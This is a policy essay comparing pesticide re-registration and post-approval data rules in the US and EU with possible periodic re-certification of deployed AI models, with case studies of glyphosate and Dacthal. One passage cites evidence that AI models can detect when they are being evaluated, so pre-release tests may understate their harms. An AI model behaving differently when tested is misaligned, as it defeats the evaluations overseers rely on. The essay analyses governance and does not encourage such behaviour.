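# Pesticide re-registration and periodic review as a model for re-certifying deployed AI models

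## How pesticides are approved, and what re-certifying an AI model would mean

Pesticide laws determine which chemicals people may sell and spray to kill weeds, insects, fungi, rodents and other pests. In the United States and the European Union, a company needs a government licence before it can sell a pesticide product. The licence is called a registration in the US and an authorisation in the EU. While the product is on sale, regulators review the licence again, order new studies, narrow the permitted uses and sometimes end the licence.

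AI companies mostly test a new model, release it, publish some of the test results, and then keep it in service while their engineers and customers alter it. Re-certification would add a repeated decision, based on current evidence, about whether a model already in use may stay in use. Whether pesticide law offers a workable template for this depends on its details, starting with how pesticides are first approved.

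### What a pesticide maker has to show

Title 7 of the U.S. Code defines a pesticide as any substance or mixture intended for "preventing, destroying, repelling, or mitigating any pest". It also includes plant growth regulators, defoliants, desiccants (which dry out plant tissue) and nitrogen stabilizers. The definition depends on intended use, so the same chemical can be sold as a pesticide in one product and a cleaning fluid in another. The active ingredient, which EU law calls the active substance, is the chemical that kills or repels the pest. The formulation is the product as sold, including solvents, surfactants and other additions. The label is the approved text that sets the permitted uses, doses and warnings, and users must follow it by law.

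A company that wants to register a pesticide applies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal body that licenses pesticides. It files the complete formula, the proposed label, every claim it means to make and the directions for use. The company also requests either general use or restricted use, which limits the product to trained applicators. It supports the application with a full description of the tests and their results, or with a citation to data that EPA may lawfully consider. EPA's *About Pesticide Registration* also lists a fee and proof that the manufacturing process is reliable. EPA scientists then estimate the danger to people through food, water, home use and work, and the danger to wildlife, plants and groundwater. Other scientists, generally also inside EPA, review those estimates.

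EPA must register the product if it can make four findings. The composition must support the claims made for the product, and the label must comply with the law. The product must do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which include effects on human health. It must also not generally cause such effects "when used in accordance with widespread and commonly recognized practice". This last finding is relevant to AI because the examiner must consider how people commonly use a product as well as how its maker describes the use.

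Approval depends mostly on what counts as "unreasonable." The U.S. Code's definition requires EPA to take into account the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. Registration therefore doesn't mean that EPA has found a product harmless. A herbicide that injures some wildlife can be registered if it helps farmers enough and a label change reduces the injury. EPA usually tries changing the label first, and refuses registration only when no restriction would make the risk reasonable. It cannot refuse a product merely because nobody needs it, and it may waive the requirement for data on whether the product works.

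Residues in food fall under a stricter rule. EPA sets a tolerance, the maximum residue that may remain on a food, and must find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from combined exposure through diet, drinking water and home use. EPA explains that it does not consider benefits in making that finding. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Pesticides* describes a narrow exception, which allows a higher limit to stand where giving up the pesticide would do the public greater harm, provided the limit is still safe for infants and children. EPA can therefore apply two tests to the same product, weighing its environmental effects against its benefits while holding its food residues to a nearly fixed safety standard.

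The EU applies a fixed safety standard more widely. Regulation 1107/2009, its main pesticide law, allows approval only if a substance, properly used, has no harmful effect on human health and no unacceptable effect on the environment. The Regulation is stricter about certain hazards. For example, a substance classed under EU law as a known or presumed human carcinogen normally fails unless human exposure is negligible, regardless of its benefit to crops. A time-limited exception exists for serious threats to crops that nothing else can contain. Member states first assess each active substance, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food risks, reviews the evidence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then decides whether to approve the substance. Member states authorise the finished products on their own territory.

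An AI regulator would first have to choose between these standards. A balancing test needs evidence of benefit as well as risk, which is scarce for AI. A "reasonable certainty" test needs a way of measuring harm that most experts trust, and few such measures exist for AI.

### From a filing duty to a safety test

The American system gained these powers over time. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) of 1947 required companies to register pesticides with the Secretary of Agriculture but did not allow the Secretary to refuse. Congress added that power in 1964. In 1972 it rewrote the whole Act, put the newly created EPA in charge of it, and strengthened the standards for registration and labels.

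That left many older products that had entered the market on thinner evidence. In 1988 Congress ordered a one-time re-examination of them, called reregistration. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 introduced the food standard described above. Raw and processed foods had previously come under different rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the 1996 Act put all pesticide residues under one set of rules. The Act also set the goal of reviewing every registration every 15 years, and a 2007 Act, mainly about fees and deadlines, made that goal binding.

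US pesticide law took 25 years to move from a compulsory filing to the modern safety test, and another 16 years passed before Congress ordered a systematic review of pesticides already on sale. AI law is somewhere near the beginning of that sequence.

### Models, systems and the moment of testing

A base model is a trained model that underlies one or more products. Its weights are the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour. A deployed system is a model as users meet it, with its instructions, filters, tools and access rules. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and alter.

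Suppose a bank rents a base model from its developer, gives it instructions about mortgages and connects it to customer records. The bank now runs a deployed system. If the bank also trains the model on past conversations with customers, it has a fine-tune. If the model's weights are open, the bank can do all of this without the developer knowing.

Most AI safety testing happens around a model's release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the state governor's request, describes pre-deployment tests as early indicators of a model's effects on society and warns that people may read them as assurances of safety. It also cites evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests may understate the harm they could do in use. A system can also change after it is tested. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points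 out that fine-tuning can alter a system's behaviour or capabilities, and that the software built around a model can alter its risks without changing the weights.

### The AI laws now in place

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by use and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to fine developers from August 2026. Developers can show that they meet the duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The Act also includes a form of re-certification for high-risk systems that an outside body has to certify. Their certificates last at most four or five years, and renewal requires a fresh assessment. These certificates cover particular uses, and none exists for a base model.

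In the United States, the states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the elements these laws share. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

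New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Every developer of a covered model must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November.

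Registration under New York's RAISE Act differs from pesticide registration because it applies to the company instead of the product, and no official has to find a model acceptable before it goes on sale. The pesticide statute it looks most like is the one from 1947.

### The argument over approval

The idea of requiring a regulator's permission for AI models is about a decade old and has usually borrowed from drug regulation. In 2016 Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed "An FDA for Algorithms", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines in the United States. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that licensing would lead to technological stagnation.

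Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has long studied the FDA, and his co-author Ezell try to go beyond the metaphor by defining approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a step such as release, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Because the regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, the firm tests more than it would otherwise. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to behave well now, because its future profits depend on future approvals.

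The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) bases its case more on the need for evidence. AI Now, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says much of the drug industry was opaque until companies had to produce evidence in order to sell, and it sees the same opacity in AI. It also wants proof that AI products work, arguing that nobody can weigh risks against benefits that are merely asserted. The institute does not endorse a new agency, and it acknowledges the FDA's faults, including a revolving door with industry and a budget that relies on company fees.

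Frontier AI poorly meets the conditions that, according to Carpenter and Ezell, make drug approval possible: the regulator can identify the product and find the firms, tests measure known harms, and development is hard to hide. It is unclear which modifications to an AI model create a new product. Nobody can list the possible harms in advance or estimate their probabilities, whereas liver damage from drugs has a large literature and standard measurements. Cheaper training could bring in many small developers, and a lab in a loosely regulated country could stay out of the regulator's reach, although large training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to notice them. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles.

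AI Now reaches a similar view by examining the FDA's methods. It finds that they carry over best to specific applications, where someone can check whether the product is safe and works as intended, and that they may be unworkable for base models.

Pesticides share nearly all the conditions on Carpenter and Ezell's list. A pesticide has a molecule, a formula, a known manufacturer and a set of standard toxicity studies. The objections to an FDA for AI therefore apply to a pesticide model too. The pesticide model does add periodic review after approval, where the drug model is weakest. AI Now describes a significant drop in the FDA's ability to act once a drug is on the market. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite supports this. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had promised 85 follow-up studies and completed 26 of them five years later. A regulator that has a standing duty to reopen every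 licence, and can suspend one when required data don't arrive, should in principle do better.

Carpenter and Ezell did not regard their objections as final. Federal drug law also began, in 1906, with powers that applied only after sale, and they expected regulators to learn from lighter rules what a stricter regime would need. Regulators could learn this from New York's register and incident reports if the state finds the people to read them. Carpenter and Ezell counted more than 60,000 bank examiners at US agencies in 2022. The New York office that will run the register made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

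Later proposals have mostly dealt with initial approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines an approval scheme for frontier models based on those for drugs and aircraft, and notes that both regulators put significant effort into monitoring after approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the US Constitution allows for licensing of training, the release of weights, and access through a developer's interface. Before development began, developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

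This literature mentions pesticides only in passing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* has a short section that approves of how re-evaluation keeps the rules in line with current science, and of combining fines for violations with support for safer practice. It cautions, though, that a government can confine pesticides to a territory far more easily than it can confine computing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the EPA permit that a US company needs to test an unregistered pesticide, as a lesson for AI that companies use internally before release. Nobody seems to have published a full scheme for AI modelled on pesticide re-review, so the comparison below does not build on an earlier one.

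## Reviews on a fixed schedule

A US pesticide registration has no expiry date, but EPA must review each one at least every 15 years and decide whether it still meets the standard for registration. An EU approval expires after 10 years at first, and up to 15 years after a renewal, unless the Commission grants another term. The European rules are much tougher on companies, but both regulators run late, and the pesticide usually stays on sale until the review is finished.

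### The steps of a US review

EPA reviews pesticides in cases, each covering one active ingredient or a group of related ones. It opens a case by creating a public docket, an online file where it posts its assessments and takes comments at several stages. The first main document is a preliminary work plan, which describes the registered uses, what EPA already knows about the risks, which studies are missing and when it expects to finish. After reading the comments, EPA issues a final work plan and orders the manufacturers to provide the missing studies.

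EPA scientists then write draft risk assessments for human health and for wildlife and plants. After taking more comments, EPA issues a proposed interim decision listing the changes it wants, such as lower doses, protective clothing, unsprayed strips beside water, or an end to some uses. In the interim decision that follows, EPA answers the main comments and tells companies to submit amended labels.

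EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) describes three of the other legal duties EPA must meet before the final decision closes a case. EPA must assess the danger to endangered species and, where necessary, consult two federal wildlife agencies. It must take account of screening for hormone-like effects. Where several pesticides harm people by the same biological process, it must also assess their combined risk. Together, the pesticide review and the endangered-species work for a single ingredient typically take at least four years and sometimes more than 12.

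This is why EPA relies so heavily on interim decisions, which put new restrictions on labels years before the endangered-species work is done. EPA often counts interim and final decisions together, which makes its progress look greater than it is. Atrazine, a widely used herbicide, already had an interim decision when EPA's *Upcoming Registration Review Actions* listed an updated one for fiscal 2026.

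A simple review can finish on time. Sprout growers use 4-CPA, a growth regulator, on germinating mung beans. Aidala (2026) reports in *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* that EPA found no risks from the registered uses of 4-CPA and issued a final decision on 28 September 2026, three days before the legal deadline.

The schedule sets a minimum frequency for reviews, but EPA can act on a pesticide at any time if it finds an urgent risk.

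### What happens when the review is late

In the US, almost nothing happens when EPA misses a review deadline. As the first deadline approached in 2022, EPA announced that pesticides with unfinished reviews could stay on the market under their existing labels. A legal commentary on Mondaq explains that the review provision does not let EPA cancel a registration without going through the full, separate cancellation procedure. A missed deadline therefore doesn't hurt the manufacturer, and may even help by delaying any new restrictions.

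Under the EU's Regulation 1107/2009, a manufacturer that wants to keep an active substance on the market must apply for renewal at least three years before the approval ends. One member state drafts a new assessment and another checks it. EFSA publishes the draft for comment, runs a review by experts from the member states and issues its conclusions. The Commission then proposes a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. Without renewal, the approval lapses, and products containing the substance have to leave the market after a period for using up stocks. Candidates for substitution, which are substances the EU hopes to replace with safer ones, are approved for at most seven years at a time.

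Article 17 requires the Commission to postpone an approval's expiry if, for reasons beyond the applicant's control, it is about to expire before the authorities have decided. The postponement lasts as long as the examination needs. This protects a company that files on time from losing its product because, for example, a national agency is short of toxicologists. But the Commission came to use the clause routinely, often extending the approvals of many substances in one regulation. The fungicide boscalid received a ten-year approval in 2008 that was still in force in early 2025 after repeated extensions.

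Environmental groups challenged the practice, and on 19 February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled for them in three cases concerning the fungicides boscalid and dimoxystrobin and the weedkiller glyphosate. The court held that extensions are temporary and exceptional, and that the Commission may not grant them automatically or systematically. The Commission must examine each case and establish that the applicant did not contribute to the delay, for example by submitting an incomplete file.

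The rulings left the escape clause in place but restored some of the original incentive, because manufacturers that stall can now lose their approval.

### Forty years of missed deadlines

Congress set EPA a tight schedule for the reregistration it ordered in 1988. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required EPA to publish its first list of ingredients within 70 days, 150 more within four months, another 150 within seven months and the rest within ten. Companies then had to identify gaps in their data and fill them. Congress expected the process to take about nine years.

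EPA took twenty years to complete its reregistration decisions on ingredients, finishing in 2008 with work on individual products still to come. Congress had moved the original deadline, and PolicyRisk's summary of the current statute gives 3 October 2008 as the date for ingredients not used on food. By then registration review had begun, with a first deadline of 1 October 2022 for everything registered before October 2007.

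EPA missed that deadline too. Of 726 cases, it had issued interim decisions in 431 and final decisions in 151, leaving 144 with neither. The agency blamed the rush of disinfectant applications during the COVID-19 pandemic, late data from manufacturers, litigation and the complexity of the remaining chemicals. The rush of applications is the most worrying of these for AI, because scheduled reviews compete for the same staff as urgent work, and an AI regulator would face urgent work with every major release or incident.

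Congress responded by extending the deadline to 1 October 2026 (EPA, 2023). Because some newer pesticides were also coming due, the list had grown to 799 cases by the end of fiscal 2025, according to EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report*. EPA had issued interim or final decisions in 639 of them. Of the remaining 160, 66 did not yet have a draft risk assessment.

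EPA had made little progress in the extra time. It had made 582 interim or final decisions by September 2022 and 639 three years later, an increase of 57. To clear the remaining 160 cases in the last year, it would have needed to decide nearly three times as many as in the previous three years.

EPA does not seem to have published a count for the day the deadline passed, and its *Agriculture News and Alerts* had no item about it by mid-October. According to that publication, EPA closed 19 cases in September because companies' last US registrations for those pesticides had already been cancelled. The glyphosate case was certainly still open, and others probably were too. An edition of EPA's schedule that still listed steps for 2024 as upcoming put draft risk assessments for ADBAC and DDAC, two groups of common disinfectants, in fiscal 2027, which began on the day of the deadline. The same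 schedule left out several cases because EPA did not know when the necessary data would arrive.

The backlog looks much larger if only final decisions count. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026) reports final decisions in roughly 150 of the original 726 cases, mostly for antimicrobials and products with low use or low toxicity. The Center campaigns for tighter pesticide rules, but its figure is close to EPA's from 2022. Most of the chemicals that farmers use most heavily still lack final decisions.

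Congress may extend the deadlines again. Section 10204 of the House farm bill, as of April 2026, would move them to 2031. The House passed its bill and a Senate committee approved another version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill*. Congress had not finished the legislation when the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Congressional Priorities to Deliver for Farmers Before Year's End* urged it to do so before adjourning.

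Thirty organisations, including the Center for Biological Diversity, opposed the extension. In their letter, they predicted that the industry would ask for another five years in every future farm bill. They wanted Congress to extend the deadline one year at a time, and only if EPA made substantial progress on the most dangerous pesticides. They also proposed that EPA complete reviews of at least 100 active ingredients a year. Their underlying claim is that EPA acts against pesticides only when a deadline forces it to. The record partly supports this, but EPA has also missed deadlines that carried no consequences.

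### Glyphosate, from 1974 to 2026

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup and one of the most heavily used weedkillers in the world. It first went on sale in the US in 1974, and EPA completed its reregistration in 1993. In 2009 the agency opened a registration review, which should have been finished by 2022.

In March 2015, six years into that review, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. EPA disagreed, concluding in its draft human health assessment of December 2017 that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies weighed the studies differently and asked somewhat different questions. The cancer agency judges whether a substance can cause cancer under some conditions, while EPA estimates the risk at the exposures it expects. EPA proposed an interim decision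 in 2019 and issued it in early 2020.

Environmental and farmworker groups sued. In June 2022 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the human health part of the decision, finding that EPA had not followed its own cancer guidelines and that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The court also sent the ecological part back to EPA and gave it until 1 October 2022 to issue a new one. EPA decided it could not meet that deadline and withdrew the rest of the interim decision in September.

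The glyphosate review was then back at the assessment stage. EPA's schedule listed a new proposed decision and an interim decision for fiscal 2026. In late August 2026, with five weeks of that fiscal year left, the agency was still asking for comments on a search of published studies for a forthcoming assessment of risks to human health. On 22 September it announced an agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services to widen the evidence available for the review, which it described as "ongoing". Glyphosate had stayed on sale throughout, and the Supreme Court had meanwhile taken up a dispute about its label.

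The EU approved glyphosate for fixed terms, but it also had long delays. The first approval ran for ten years from July 2002, and several extensions carried it to December 2017. In late November 2017, weeks before it expired, the member states narrowly backed a five-year renewal. EFSA needed more time, so the Commission added a year, which was the extension the General Court later considered. In November 2023 the member states did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the decision passed to the Commission, which renewed the approval until December 2033.

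The EU therefore made two full renewal decisions in the period when EPA made one interim decision and withdrew it. The EU was still late, but the expiry dates forced it to decide eventually, and in 2017 the political pressure around the date led to a shorter term than the Commission had first wanted. However, EPA withdrew its decision because a court had examined its reasoning closely, and a faster review with the same reasoning would have been no better.

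### The retreat from fixed schedules

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove expiry dates from the approvals of most active substances. Candidates for substitution and substances approved under special exceptions would keep fixed terms, and the Commission would select others for a fresh review when the evidence justified one. The proposal was part of a larger package on food and feed safety, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

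The Commission argues that national agencies spend much of their time re-examining substances whether or not anything about them has changed, while applications for new ones wait, including biological products that could replace older chemicals. Under a targeted system, toxicologists would work where they are most useful. Manufacturers also want more certainty about what they will be able to sell.

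Environmental groups answer that companies produce the evidence because approvals expire. A company facing renewal has to hand over up-to-date studies and search the recent literature. Under an unlimited approval, someone else would first have to find signs of harm and persuade the Commission to open a review. The Commission can already reopen an approval early under Article 21 of the Regulation, but it has used this power much less often than the renewal procedure. This argument seems stronger than the general appeal to precaution, because if regulators rarely open optional reviews now, making more reviews optional will probably mean fewer reviews.

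In 2013 Australia's parliament adopted a scheme under which approvals of active ingredients and registrations of products would expire after a set period of 7 to 15 years unless the holder applied again. The government elected later that year called this red tape. The national regulator could already reconsider any chemical when it had cause for concern, and the government argued that routine applications would add costs but little safety. Parliament repealed the scheme in 2014, before anyone could tell whether it worked. Critics pointed out that some chemicals stayed in use in Australia long after Europe had dropped them.

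Canada's pesticide law still has a 15-year review cycle, but the regulator, Health Canada, has been moving towards what it calls continuous oversight. It would follow new evidence between the major reviews and concentrate on pesticides whose risks appear to have changed. This reform is milder than the Commission's but responds to the same complaint, that a fixed schedule treats every chemical alike.

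### How long an AI model stays in service

Most commercial AI models would be retired before a 15-year review came due. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in ChatGPT in March 2023 and removed it in April 2025, though it continued selling the model to software developers. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. Each of these periods lasted about two years, less than the four years or more that a single EPA review takes.

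AI models therefore have to be reviewed more often, and each review has to be shorter. Reviews can be shortened to some extent because testers can put a model through thousands of trials in days, whereas a cancer study in rats takes about two years. But more frequent reviews would require more decisions. EPA has issued final or interim decisions in 639 cases since registration review began, or about 35 a year. A regulator that reviewed 30 deployed models twice a year would need to issue 60 decisions a year.

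Some models also stay in use much longer than two years. Anyone who downloaded the weights of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, can run it indefinitely. A hospital or a bank may keep an old model because its staff have tested their own procedures against it. These cases resemble pesticides more closely, and they are also where developers have the least commercial reason to keep testing.

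The reason for repeating a review also differs somewhat. A pesticide's molecule stays the same for decades while scientists learn more about it. An AI model's risks can change considerably within two years, even if its weights stay the same, because people find new ways around its safeguards, connect it to new tools and use it for tasks its developer never tested.

### Intervals already in AI rules

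Article 44 of the EU AI Act sets the longest interval. Certificates last up to five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, and up to four years for the other high-risk uses the Act lists. The body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. Few of the listed uses need a certificate, because developers may assess most of them internally. A four-year certificate could also outlast the system's base model, and perhaps its replacement too.

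The Code of Practice for general-purpose models has shorter intervals. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm agree to assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. They also give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release, and must update the report when they have reason to think its safety argument no longer holds. They promise to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is due within a month. That exception makes sense as a way to limit the regulator's workload, but it assumes that people will stop using the older model.

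California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act requires a similar annual review.

Most of these duties recur far more often than anything in pesticide law. Apart from Article 44, though, they require the developer to reassess and report, but don't require an official to decide at the end of the interval whether a particular model may stay in service. A developer could meet every deadline with a well-written update, and the AI Office or the state would have to find its own reason to act.

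### Should a model's certificate expire?

*Certified Safe*, Salvador's 2024 proposal for approving frontier models, would issue certificates without expiry dates, arguing that they "need not require regular renewal" because AI capabilities are moving so quickly. The reasoning seems to be that a model would usually be obsolete before its renewal date. Salvador borrows mainly from aircraft regulation, where the certificate for a type of plane also has no expiry date and regulators rely on continuing duties to keep it safe.

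Under Salvador's scheme, the regulator and the developer would periodically run new capability tests together, using the best available methods for drawing out what the model can do, because new techniques can make an old model more effective. Developers would tell the regulator before fine-tuning a model to fix a safety problem. If the change was significant, they would repeat a sample of the tests, normally with the model still in service. They would also report incidents. The frequency of inspections would depend on the risk, and the regulator could fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

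This is close to the system the European Commission now wants for pesticides, and it has the same attraction. The regulator can spend its time on the models that worry it instead of processing a renewal for a model that the developer will withdraw in three months.

The best reply comes from US experience with pesticides. Under Salvador's scheme, as under US registration review, the product stays on the market until the regulator has finished its review and built a case against it. If the tests are late or the results are ambiguous, the developer loses nothing. EPA had a statutory deadline, public dockets and published schedules, but a year before its second deadline, 160 cases still lacked even an interim decision. A regulator that ran periodic tests but had no deadline for a decision would be under less pressure than EPA was. An expiry date gives the developer a reason to supply good evidence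 early, because the model has to come out of service if no decision is made by then.

How well that works depends on which delays the regulator excuses. If it extends every late case, as the Commission did for years, the expiry date becomes a formality. The General Court's rule could carry over to AI quite directly. When a review runs late, a developer would get an extension if it had filed complete evidence on time, but not if it had caused the delay.

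Expiry should also be less disruptive for AI than for pesticides, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers. A farmer who loses a herbicide may have no good substitute, while a developer usually has a newer model ready, though customers would still need notice and time to test it. An expiry date would have much less effect on open-weight models, because a lapsed certificate could stop the developer from distributing the weights but would not remove the copies people already have.

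Salvador is probably right that long renewal terms make little sense for AI. A four-year term would miss most models. With a one-year term, a model like GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus would be reviewed once while it was in wide use. The regulator could waive the review for a model with a firm retirement date a few weeks away.

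## Evidence demanded after approval

EPA's 15-year reviews depend on evidence gathered in between. US law gives the agency three ways to get evidence about pesticides already on sale. EPA can order manufacturers to carry out new studies, manufacturers must report signs of harm when they learn of them, and EPA can approve some products on condition that manufacturers submit missing studies later.

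### Orders for new studies

EPA calls an order for new studies a data call-in. When the agency decides it needs more data to keep a registration in effect, the U.S. Code requires it to notify every company that holds a registration for that pesticide. Each company then has 90 days to show that it is taking appropriate steps to get the data. The notice sets due dates for the studies and sometimes interim dates, according to EPA's *Suspension of Registrations under FIFRA*. EPA's template for these notices requires new studies to follow Good Laboratory Practices, which are federal rules for laboratories. These rules matter because companies supply the studies on their own products.

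Several companies often sell the same active ingredient, and it would be wasteful for each to repeat the same animal tests. They may therefore agree to run a study jointly or share its cost, if they tell EPA within the same 90 days. Every company that agrees to share the cost may then rely on the results. If the companies haven't settled terms 60 days after telling EPA, any of them can start binding arbitration. Courts can reopen the arbitrator's decision only for fraud or similar misconduct.

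Companies that apply later also have to pay for the data they rely on. For 15 years after a company submits a study, EPA may use it to support a competitor's application only if the competitor has offered compensation. If the two can't agree on the amount, an arbitrator sets it, and EPA does not delay the registration in the meantime. For the first ten years, competitors generally need the owner's permission to use the original data on a new active ingredient.

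If a company ignores a call-in, EPA can issue a notice of intent to suspend its registration. The suspension takes effect after 30 days unless the company complies or someone the suspension would harm requests a hearing. The hearing covers only whether the company did what EPA ordered and what happens to existing stocks, and a decision is due within 75 days of the request. EPA doesn't have to prove that the pesticide is dangerous. This process gives a call-in much more force than a registration review deadline.

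Suspension is a limited penalty. It generally stops the company and its distributors from selling the product, but customers who already have it may keep using it. EPA's list of suspended products, last updated in June 2025, had 46 entries. Many were minor consumer goods such as pool algaecides and flea shampoos, and two entries dated from December 1984. For a product that sells poorly, abandoning the registration is probably cheaper than paying for the studies.

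### Dacthal, from 2013 to 2024

Dacthal (DCPA) was a weedkiller that American farmers used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. By 1999, EPA had seen signs that it affected the thyroid in rats. In 2013 the agency sent AMVAC, the only manufacturer, a data call-in for more than 20 studies, due in January 2016. One was to compare thyroid effects in adult animals with those in their young before and after birth.

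AMVAC submitted several studies that EPA considered insufficient, and it did not submit the thyroid study. EPA waited until April 2022 to issue a notice of intent to suspend, a step that EPA (2024) describes as very rarely used. The thyroid study arrived four months later, more than six years late.

According to the emergency order in the Federal Register (2024), the study found disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, while the mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects at 10 milligrams per kilogram. EPA estimated that some people handling the product took in as much as 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In people, such disturbances before birth can lead to low birth weight, impaired brain development and lower IQ. A pregnant worker could therefore have had no symptoms while her child was being harmed, and years later doctors would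 have been unlikely to trace the child's problems to a pesticide.

EPA's assessment of these risks, published in May 2023, found that they were serious for unborn babies. Meanwhile, after a hearing, EPA had suspended the registration for the concentrated form used in manufacturing because other studies were still missing. It lifted that suspension in November 2023 because AMVAC had by then sent enough data, and a suspension for missing data ends when the data arrive, whatever they show. In August 2024, EPA stopped all sale and use with a separate emergency order. AMVAC then agreed to give up its registrations, and EPA issued the final cancellation on 22 October 2024.

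The call-in produced the evidence that led EPA to take Dacthal off the market. Watching for sick farmworkers would not have revealed that evidence. EPA let the study run more than six years late before threatening the one penalty that seems to have worked, and then took about two years to get from the study to the cancellation.

### Reports of harm

Section 6(a)(2) of FIFRA also requires a manufacturer to tell EPA, without waiting for an order, whenever it has further factual information about unreasonable adverse effects of its pesticide. The detailed rules, in the eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information*, cover both studies and incidents.

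A company has 30 days to submit a study that shows a new kind of harm, or a known harm at a lower dose or a higher rate. If a study suggests a link between the pesticide and human illness, the company must report it even if it considers the link insignificant. If the company stops a relevant study early, it must report that and explain why. These rules make it harder for a company to withhold a study by leaving it unfinished or privately deciding that its results are insignificant.

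The threshold for incidents is low. The company must report if it knows that a person, animal or plant that was not the target may have been exposed and may have suffered harm, provided it can find out the place, the product and a person to contact. It doesn't need evidence that the pesticide caused the harm. The deadline depends on severity:

| Type of incident | When the company must report |
|---|---|
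| Alleged human death | Within 15 days of learning of the allegation |
| Life-threatening or otherwise more serious human illness; large wildlife kills, such as 200 flocking birds or five birds of prey | Collected for 30 days, then due within another 30 |
| Minor or unspecified human symptoms; smaller wildlife incidents | Collected for 90 days, then due within another 60, mostly as simple counts |

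EPA can therefore learn of a life-threatening poisoning up to two months after the company did. The volume of reports helps explain the batching. An undated National Law Review article reports that EPA raised its estimate of submissions under section 6(a)(2) from 93,000 to about 108,000. EPA had also demanded sales figures after a jump in incidents involving flea treatments applied to pets' skin. Without those figures, nobody could tell whether incidents had risen because a product had become more dangerous or because more people were using it.

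EPA also receives incident reports from sources with no commercial interest in the pesticide. EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Incidents* lists state regulators, poison control centres, a public information line and a workplace surveillance programme whose staff investigate cases to confirm them. In July 2023 the agency put ten years of incident data online and promised monthly updates. Before that, outsiders generally had to file a freedom-of-information request or wait for a summary in a registration review. EPA (2023) warns that nobody has checked the data for accuracy or completeness, so they can help identify what to investigate but can't show how often a pesticide harms people.

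### Approval before the studies are finished

A conditional registration lets a company start selling a pesticide while some of the required data are still missing. EPA may grant one for a product very similar to others on the market, or for a new use of an existing pesticide, if the approval would not significantly increase the risk. The test is stricter for a new active ingredient. The company must not have had enough time to produce the data, EPA must find that use in the meantime will cause no unreasonable harm, and the use must be in the public interest.

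This arrangement depends on somebody checking that the studies arrive. In *Pesticides* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA could not reliably say how many conditional registrations it had granted. Its database did not let staff change a product's status once the company had met the conditions. Staff had also classified products as "conditional" when they needed only a label change. More seriously, EPA had no reliable way to track whether companies had sent the missing data on time. It tended to discover gaps during other work, such as when a company asked to change its registration. GAO concluded that a pesticide could stay on sale for years without EPA receiving and reviewing the data.

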